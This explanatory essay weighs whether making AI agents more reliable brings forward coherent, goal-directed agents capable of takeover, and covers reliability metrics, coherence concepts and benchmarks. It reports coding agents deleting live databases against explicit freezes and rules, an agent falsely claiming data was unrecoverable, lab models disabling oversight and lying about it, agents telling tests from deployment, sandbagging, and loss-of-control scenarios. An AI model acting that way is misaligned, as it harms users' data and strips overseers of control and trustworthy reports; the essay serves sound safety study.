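# Whether making AI agents more reliable hastens the arrival of coherent, dangerous agents

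## The worry and the opposing view

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and do research. Agents still fail erratically at this work. They lose track of the task, contradict an earlier attempt or delete the wrong file. Many researchers therefore work on reliability, or how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs and how limited the harm is when it fails. Reliability differs from the average success rate. Two agents may each complete eight tasks in ten, but if one always fails on the same two tasks and the other fails on any two at random, people can plan around only the first agent's failures.

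Much of the work on making AI agents more reliable counts as safety work, since it prevents accidents. But it may also make it easier for AI systems to take over, meaning to gain control of human affairs that people cannot reverse. To do so, they would need to carry out long plans steadily, and an agent that no longer loses track of its task can carry out a long plan. The opposing view is that reliability makes agents safer throughout, because people can test a reliable agent, foresee what it will do and correct it.

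### How a language model becomes an agent

Most agents are built around a language model. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of text and then refines it, partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. When a task takes many steps, the reward may come only at the end, such as when a finished program passes its tests, and training then strengthens whatever sequences of steps tended to earn the reward.

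A trained model produces only text. To act, it needs surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding. The software gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model writes its reasoning and a request, such as to run a command. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. One attempt, from instruction to end, is called a run. The model's choice of words is usually partly random, so two runs of the same task can take different paths, and an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed anything.

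Training of this kind shapes behaviour without giving the developer full control over what the model learns. A model is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this happens. First, the reward may be a poor measure of the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old spot.

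### Two ways for an agent to do harm

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. After about nine days, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on some 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes before the deletion, and by SaaStr's account the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the live database because the same database was used for development. It ran the destructive commands after some queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it by hand.

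The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but such an explanation is also generated text and is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model.

Such cases still occur with more capable models. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes one from 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login credentials while working in a test environment. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage in nine seconds. The storage turned out to hold the live database and its backups. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation, though it later restored the data. The company's founder, Jer Crane, pointed out that PocketOS had paid for the best model on sale and had written explicit safety rules into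 the project. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Here, an erratic failure is one that serves no goal and often does not recur when someone reruns the task. The Replit deletion fits well because it helped nobody, and although the false statement about recovery nearly made Lemkin lose the data, the agent did nothing to prevent the restoration. Replit then separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. The PocketOS case fits less well because that agent worked around an obstacle, which looks more like misplaced persistence than confusion.

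The other kind of harm depends on persistence. A misaligned agent that does not lose track could work toward its unintended goal over days or weeks, behave well while people are watching, and treat their attempts to stop it as obstacles to get past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the extreme case loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires three conditions: the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity. The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, evading monitoring and carrying out long plans despite obstacles. Researchers have seen crude versions of this behavior in the laboratory, where some models instructed to reach a goal "at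 all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios weakly plausible and concluded that this was enough to justify further study.

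The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Making an agent steadier prevents the damage it does by losing track of its user's goal, but it worsens the damage done by a misaligned agent, which would then more consistently pursue a goal that nobody set.

### The worry in four premises

Different writers supply different parts of the worry. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Reliability work lengthens the tasks that agents can finish.
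2. Agents that finish long tasks are more goal-directed: they keep steering toward an outcome when obstacles arise.
3. Unreliability now limits what a misaligned agent could do.
4. Safety-motivated reliability work brings such agents forward by more than it brings forward the means of keeping them safe.

If all four hold, people who make agents more reliable to improve safety are, on balance, hastening the danger they most want to avoid.

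Reliability researchers themselves come close to stating premise 1. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the reliability of agents on long tasks, describes its work as dual-use because more reliable agents can complete longer and more consequential tasks with less human oversight. Its concern is modest. The remaining failures will matter more, so people should match their oversight to the stakes. This concern does not extend to takeover, but the worry about takeover depends on the same step from fewer errors to longer unsupervised work.

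Premise 2 moves the argument from what agents accomplish to what they are like. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares holds that succeeding at long tasks and behaving as though one wants something are nearly the same thing. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the essay, remarked that investors lament AI's lack of drive, while people worried about AI find it reassuring. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point that long tasks reward stable responses to setbacks, although the personas, or characters, that current models present still drift over long sessions. Premise 2 does not imply that such agents are misaligned, since an agent can steadily pursue exactly what its user asked for. It implies only that an agent with the wrong goal will pursue it just as persistently.

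Premise 3 holds that errors still keep a misaligned agent from doing serious harm. In support, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents lacked the sustained autonomy that loss of control would require, because they failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the premise needs care, because the length of task at which errors stop agents is growing quickly. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and it found that the length of task agents can carry out on their own had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019.

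Errors may also hold agents back less directly. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons: more capable models are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone detecting it, people will give them more work and wider access, and they will be better at gaining power. The second reason is the most relevant to reliability. People now check agents' work and restrict their access largely because mistakes can do harm. If the mistakes stopped, people would have much less reason to check. An agent could then gain the opportunity to do harm because its users had stopped checking, even if it had not become any cleverer.

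Redwood Research also offers guesses, which it calls very uncertain, about how steeply the risk rises with capability if developers make no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI systems that triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is about 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. If the risk rises that steeply, even a small gain in capability could matter.

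Most of the difficulty lies in premise 4, which compares how quickly dangerous agents arrive with how quickly methods of detecting and containing them arrive. If both arrive six months early, the danger is no greater. The premise also covers only work that people do for safety's sake. Companies would build reliable agents anyway for commercial reasons, so the premise depends on how much safety researchers add. Safety researchers do work on reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, devotes one of its main chapters to developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems.

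### The opposing argument

The case for reliability begins with the harm unreliable agents are already doing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) opens with the Replit database deletion, an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. In each case the developers had judged the system capable. The paper draws on safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, where variance is itself a fault. A reactor's protection system, for example, is not good enough if it only responds well on average. By that standard, a more reliable agent deletes fewer databases and does less damage when it does delete one.

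Reliability also makes tests more informative. A test is a sample of runs, which people hope will resemble later use. An agent that deletes a database at random in one of every thousand runs has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred test runs without doing so, in which case its owners will discover the fault in live use. A consistent fault appears the first time anyone tests the relevant task. Robustness helps in the same way. If an agent responds differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", testing one phrasing doesn't show how it will handle the other.

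More reliable agents are also easier to correct, because engineers find it hard to repair a failure they cannot reproduce. Rabanser and colleagues add that when an agent takes a different route on every run, people struggle to audit whether it kept to the rules. They also say that if an agent's stated confidence matches its real success rate, its user can decide when to trust it, when to check its work and when to take over. People worried about misalignment have a further reason to want reliability, because as long as agents regularly do strange things by accident, a strange act that serves a hidden goal will look like another accident.

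Defenders of reliability work can also question how closely reliability is tied to capability. Rabanser and colleagues treat the two as independent in principle, since a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits. Across the 15 models they tested, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of the researchers, Arvind Narayanan, has also argued that safety should not depend on models being weak. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, he proposed assuming that every model can escape and copy itself. Under that assumption, making agents more reliable does not remove a safeguard.

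### Why both can be true

A single improvement can increase both what an agent can do, which is the concern behind the worry, and how well people can foresee what it will do, which is the concern of the opposing argument. Suppose Replit's agent had become so steady that it never broke a code freeze and handled each request in much the same way every time. Lemkin could have predicted its behavior far better, but he could also have left it running unattended for a week, during which it would have pursued any wrong goal it had picked up in training.

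People may also be able to predict that an agent will resist being switched off and still be unable to switch it off, while a weak agent can be thoroughly unpredictable. Foresight helps only if people gain it early enough to act on it, and if the agent behaves in use as it does under test. The second condition may not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, and an agent could be entirely consistent within each setting while behaving differently in the two.

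Reliability here has the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues give it, which leaves out whether the agent's values are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, for the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. A misaligned agent could not be reliable in that sense, so the broader definition would rule out the worry, but the danger would remain.

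Only two doubts in the opposing argument therefore challenge premises 1 to 3, one about how far reliability and capability go together and the other about whether clumsiness was ever a safeguard. The rest of the argument concerns premise 4. Reliability work hastens the arrival of these agents, but it also gets engineers better tests, clearer audits and reproducible faults sooner, and all of these help keep agents safe.

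## What it means for an agent to be reliable

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. To use this definition, they must agree on what counts as failure, know the mix of demands on the system and limit the conditions in which it runs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet settled any of these for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, and nobody can list in advance every web page, tool and request it will meet. The researchers therefore measure four properties that recur in other industries' safety standards: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean only that the agent's failures do limited harm. The measures don't cover deliberate attacks or the agent's values, so an agent with the wrong aims could still score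 well.

### The four dimensions

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in half its runs of a task scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% of them scores 0.64. One that always fails scores 1, because the score measures consistency separately from success. Such an agent is useless for the task, but its users can learn not to give it that task.

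Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways, so the researchers compare which kinds of action the agent took, in what order, and how much each run cost. A data-analysis agent might make three tool calls for a request one time and 47 for the same request another time, which makes its costs hard to budget for. More consistency is not always better, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

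Robustness is how well an agent maintains its success rate when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The researchers make tools fail, change the format of the data or reword the instruction. They then divide the new success rate by the old one and cap the ratio at 1. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks as first worded and 60% after a rewording scores 0.75. They think such a test could have given early warning about the Replit agent by showing whether it still obeyed the order not to delete the database when someone reworded the order.

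An agent is predictable if people can tell from its stated confidence when it will succeed. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. Discrimination means stating higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and states 70% for every task is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help users choose which results to check. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which reflects both properties. They count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the difference between that number and the stated confidence, average over all tasks and subtract the average from 1. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% when it is right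 and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

To measure safety, the researchers have a language model check the record of each run for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. They multiply the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtract the result from 1 to get the safety score. They leave this score out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still get a good average.

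### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) credits the usual method of estimating it to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several programs, test them all and keep one that works. A customer who asks an airline's agent for a refund gets only one run, and the airline needs every such run to go well. A better measure in that setting is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

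If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is 0.99999999 and pass^k is 0.43. The agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, but it is also more likely than not to fail at least once. To bring pass^8 up to 0.9, p would have to rise to nearly 0.987. (The same multiplication applies to the steps within a single task, which limits how long a task an agent can finish.)

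Used together, the two measures distinguish agents that look identical on their average success rate:

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 90% of runs on every task | 0.90 | 0.64 | nearly 1 | 0.43 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails on the tenth | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Succeeds in half of runs on every task | 0.50 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
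| Always fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between pass@8 and pass^8 is 0.57 for the agent that fails at random and zero for the agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, because the second agent's results never vary.

### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

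The agents attempted each task five times. They also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with data in unfamiliar formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They turned off the randomness in the models' word choice where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

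Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes two problems that the final version of the study corrected. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed even once. The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file the software had left accessible or in online copies of the benchmark, and they blocked access to both.

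The main finding, that reliability improved much less than success rates, still held after the corrections. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording the instruction caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a research question may run an entirely different web search.

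Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs diverge more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7%, scores 0.80, which it could reach only by consistently failing most of its tasks.

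Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general, and stronger models have come out since May. Newer results suggest the problem persists. In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks involving messy emails, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that agents running on the leading models on average failed to fully complete four in ten tasks. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reported safety failures in 15.7% of attempts, across 53,100 runs of 12 models, with GPT-6 Astra in the lead. But a success rate alone does not show whether agents fail on the same tasks each time.

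### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated attempts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reported that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure.

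Part of that fall is arithmetic. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time. The lower figure need not reflect a new kind of failure, but it is the one that matters to someone who needs every answer to be right. The same five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were sometimes failing at tasks they could do. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

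Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries, so it is harder than a random sample of easy questions. It consists of single questions, with no tools or long tasks. Misperceived images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An agent that works only with text and code may therefore be steadier than these results suggest.

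### How developers make agents more reliable

Training on long tasks raises the success rate itself, because it rewards runs in which the agent avoids fatal mistakes or notices and repairs them. Consistency rises as p moves toward 1 on tasks that the agent already completes some of the time. Developers publish little about how they train their models, but Rabanser and colleagues think calibration and rule-keeping improved enough to suggest that developers had trained for them, while consistency did not. Training for consistency may make an agent less likely to discover new strategies, because it finds them by trying different things. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents could explore during development and then follow a fixed plan in use.

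Checking and retrying can turn pass@k into the success rate that users see. Suppose an agent writes a working program half the time, and an automatic test can always tell whether a program works. With up to four attempts, the agent delivers a working program 94% of the time. This requires a way to check the result, and repeating an action can do harm, as when an agent issues a refund twice because it received no reply the first time.

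Retrying a single failed tool call is simpler, since ordinary software can do it without involving the model, and it mainly improves robustness. In the study's fault tests, as the published code describes them, the software retried a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then a 50%, then a 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of all calls still failed after the retries, which may partly explain why most models performed so well despite the faults.

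A third method is voting, in which developers run the agent several times and keep the most common answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the wrong runs all agree, a vote among three runs is right 90% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time. Voting makes the agent more consistent in both cases, but on tasks it usually gets wrong, it fails more often and more consistently. The calculation assumes that runs err independently. Rabanser and colleagues point out that even different models often share training data and make the same mistakes, which weakens the benefit. Voting also works better for answers than for actions, because an agent can't send three versions of an email and then keep only the best one.

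Saved states and rollback serve the safety dimension. Software records the state of the files or database before the agent acts and restores it if something goes wrong. The copies must be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the live data. Restoring the agent itself is harder, because its state includes the conclusions it has drawn and the plan it was following, and researchers have not agreed on what an adequate snapshot would contain. Some actions, such as a payment to a stranger, may be impossible to undo. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, therefore lists rollback alongside measures that act earlier, such as permission gates, which block a tool until the agent has authority to use it.

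Finally, an agent can abstain by declining a task or handing it to a person when its confidence is low. Qi and colleagues describe agents that ask for human confirmation at that point. Abstention makes agents more predictable and prevents some harm, but they complete fewer tasks without help. It works only if agents are less confident when they are likely to fail, and often they are not. On GAIA, most models in Rabanser and colleagues' study had a modestly higher success rate on the answers they were more confident about. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted success no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Researchers have other ways to estimate confidence, including predictors that use signals inside the model, but companies that rent access to a leading model usually cannot see those signals.

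### Whether reliability is separate from capability

One objection to measuring reliability is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, so there is nothing separate to study. This matters for the worry about dangerous agents because, if reliability were just capability, all reliability work would be capability work. It would then be hard to deny premise 1, that reliability work lengthens the tasks agents can finish.

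Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix. They grant that an agent with a perfect success rate is also perfectly consistent, and that it could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. But they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two agents with the same imperfect success rate can still differ in whether people can plan around their failures.

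In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that the distinction would stop mattering for unattended, high-stakes work at a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that rate, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last. They admit that they could be wrong, and that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years.

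The metrics tie reliability to capability more closely than their answer suggests, though it is right that the two can differ. An agent that averages 90% across its tasks cannot score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, however its failures are spread, and one that averages 99% cannot score below 0.96. An agent that always claims certainty gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so its score rises as it becomes more capable, even if it never starts to express doubt. On Princeton University's tracker, the six agents with the highest success rates are also the six with the highest overall reliability. Robustness is the clearest exception, since the agent with the best robustness score completes only about half its tasks.

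Reliability also influences capability. In the same appendix, Rabanser and colleagues say they are confident that measuring reliability will help accelerate model development, because developers need to know where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. They give this as a reason to measure reliability, but it also supports premise 1.

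## What it means for an agent to be coherent or goal-directed

Premise 2 of the worry holds that agents that finish long tasks are more goal-directed. A common reply is that AI systems are too incoherent to pursue anything for long, let alone a takeover. Whether this answers the premise depends on what "coherent" means, which people disagree about. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave 11 scientists a list of 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. On average, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the coherence raters may not all have been judging the same thing.

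The debate about dangerous agents involves at least four properties:

- **Task coherence:** keeping many actions aimed at one task over a long run.
- **Unity of aims:** having the same ends across contexts, runs and time, without conflicting drives.
- **Goal-directedness:** continuing to steer toward an outcome when obstacles arise.
- **Freedom from self-defeating choices:** never taking a course that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another course open to it.

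Some researchers also call a model incoherent when its errors vary from run to run, but this kind of incoherence measures the model's mistakes rather than its aims.

### Staying on task

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests task coherence by having agents run a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each step is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep the steps working together for up to 2,000 messages. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in one run the model never stocked the machine. It treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure, then tried to contact the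 FBI when the daily fee continued.

Those models are long out of date, but the run is a clear case of lost task coherence. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

Task coherence is the closest of the four properties to reliability, because an agent that stops losing track of its work becomes both more coherent and more reliable. Task coherence does not depend on where the task came from or on whether the agent would take up the same task again tomorrow.

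### Having the same aims everywhere

Unity of aims concerns what stays the same between tasks. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes this idea precise by proposing that an agent's decisions should change if and only if a relevant detail changes. Models often fall short of this. The paper cites research in which whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended more on how the question was phrased than on which model was asked.

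Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' values are coherent, reasoning that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the statement as the statement became more desirable. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of its 3,000 comparisons with reasoning turned off and 59% with reasoning turned on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions fails a comparison. Even so, the results count against Mazeika and colleagues' earlier claim that models' values become more coherent as the models grow.

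*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested preferences closer to takeover by offering eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and limits on the models' own abilities, among other things. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only five showed a meaningfully coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model with a settled aim of avoiding shutdown should have shown a more coherent preference, unless it was hiding the aim. But both experiments had models choose between written options, which is weak evidence about how an agent would act during a long task.

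Many safety researchers want AI systems to have more unified aims. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent in untested situations only if its choices there follow from the same values as its choices in tested ones, and they suggest using their test to train more coherent agents. Greater coherence would make an agent with good values safer, but it would lead an agent with bad values to act on them in more situations.

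### Steering past obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares treats a system as goal-directed if it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

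The definition is hard to test because it mixes effort with ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may be pursuing a goal as well as it can. An agent with a hidden goal might behave as its developers wish, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so helps it achieve that goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability by measuring how fully an agent uses the abilities it has:

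goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure the blocks only roughly. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the agent measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain, so it scores 0.75. A clumsier agent that reaches 16 cm scores 1 if that is the most its skill allows. The researchers estimated what each model could achieve at full ability by testing each skill separately. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

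A second test is closer to Soares's definition. The agent has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapses partway through, and the researchers record whether the agent starts again or gives up.

An agent that skips a measurement it could easily have made is also less reliable. Training it to take the measurement would make it both more reliable and more goal-directed, which gives premise 2 some support. Everitt and colleagues warn that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI system using unsafe or unethical means to a long-term end. They note that under many ethical principles, an agent should be only partially goal-directed. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

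### Avoiding self-defeating choices

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if it avoids self-defeating choices. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can trade in a circle and end up with the original fruit, three pennies poorer. Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent can be sure of avoiding such losses only if it acts as though it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a numerical score for outcomes. They have then inferred that advanced AI will pursue goals. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem shows that avoiding such losses requires maximising expected utility. An agent may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even after someone adds a dollar to the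 egg. Such an agent cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, but it can still avoid these losses by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputes the inference to goals, because any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* responds that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals, even if it does not logically require them to. That claim is weaker than a theorem, so premise 2 has to rest mainly on what long tasks require of an agent.

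### Relative and absolute coherence

In early 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, proposed distinguishing "relative coherence" from "absolute coherence". Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they would work after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things, such as many actions over a long time in service of one task.

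The commenter's example was Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but is probably less unified, since a company that small has few departments that could duplicate each other's work. Similarly, someone who learns some theorems from a textbook without seeing how they relate to anything else may be able to solve more problems, but the new knowledge fits poorly with the old.

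Absolute coherence is close to task coherence. Relative coherence overlaps with unity of aims and with freedom from self-defeating choices. It compares a system with its own potential, so it can fall while the system becomes more powerful.

Another commenter used a similar distinction to explain Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which phrased its question about coherence in three ways. Two phrasings concerned how well a single utility function, or a self-consistent set of goals, explains what an entity does. Those favour simple things with one obvious purpose. The other concerned how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity with many complicated aims can do well on that if the aims do not interfere with each other, but a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment does badly.

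### Five test cases

A thermostat has one aim and never acts against it. It will warm a room again after someone opens a window, but it can do nothing if the boiler breaks. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein classed thermostats as extremely coherent and unintelligent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay objected that this notion of coherence scores simple reflexes highly.

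A chess program is more goal-directed, because it steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. But an ordinary chess program only chooses moves on the board, and does nothing to prevent someone from closing it in the middle of a game it is winning.

A large company can spend years bringing a product to market, finding ways around lawsuits and shortages, while its departments fight over the budget. A person who wants both to write a novel and to advance in a demanding job may pursue each goal persistently. The two compete for time, but pursuing both is self-defeating only if the person handles the trade-off badly, for example by dropping each one whenever it begins to go well.

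The last case is a language model that follows each instruction faithfully but has no aim across conversations. It might spend one conversation building a spam filter, fixing every bug until the filter works, and the next helping someone get past that same filter. Although following instructions could be called its single aim, the model doesn't try to get more instructions or resist a user who tries to end the conversation. A system that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible would do the first and might do the second.

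| Case | Task coherence | Unity of aims | Goal-directedness | Avoids self-defeating choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only for one repeated action | High | Low | Yes, trivially |
| Chess program | High within a game | High | High on the board, none off it | Mostly |
| Large company | High | Low | High | Often not |
| Person with conflicting projects | High within each project | Low | High within each project | Depends on how they balance the projects |
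| Instruction-following model | High within each conversation | Low | High within each conversation | Has no lasting aim to defeat |

### What a takeover would need

A takeover would involve many steps, and people would try to stop it, so an agent would need both task coherence and goal-directedness that extends beyond its assigned task to the people overseeing it. The chess program has plenty of both within a game but is harmless because it treats only its opponent's moves as obstacles.

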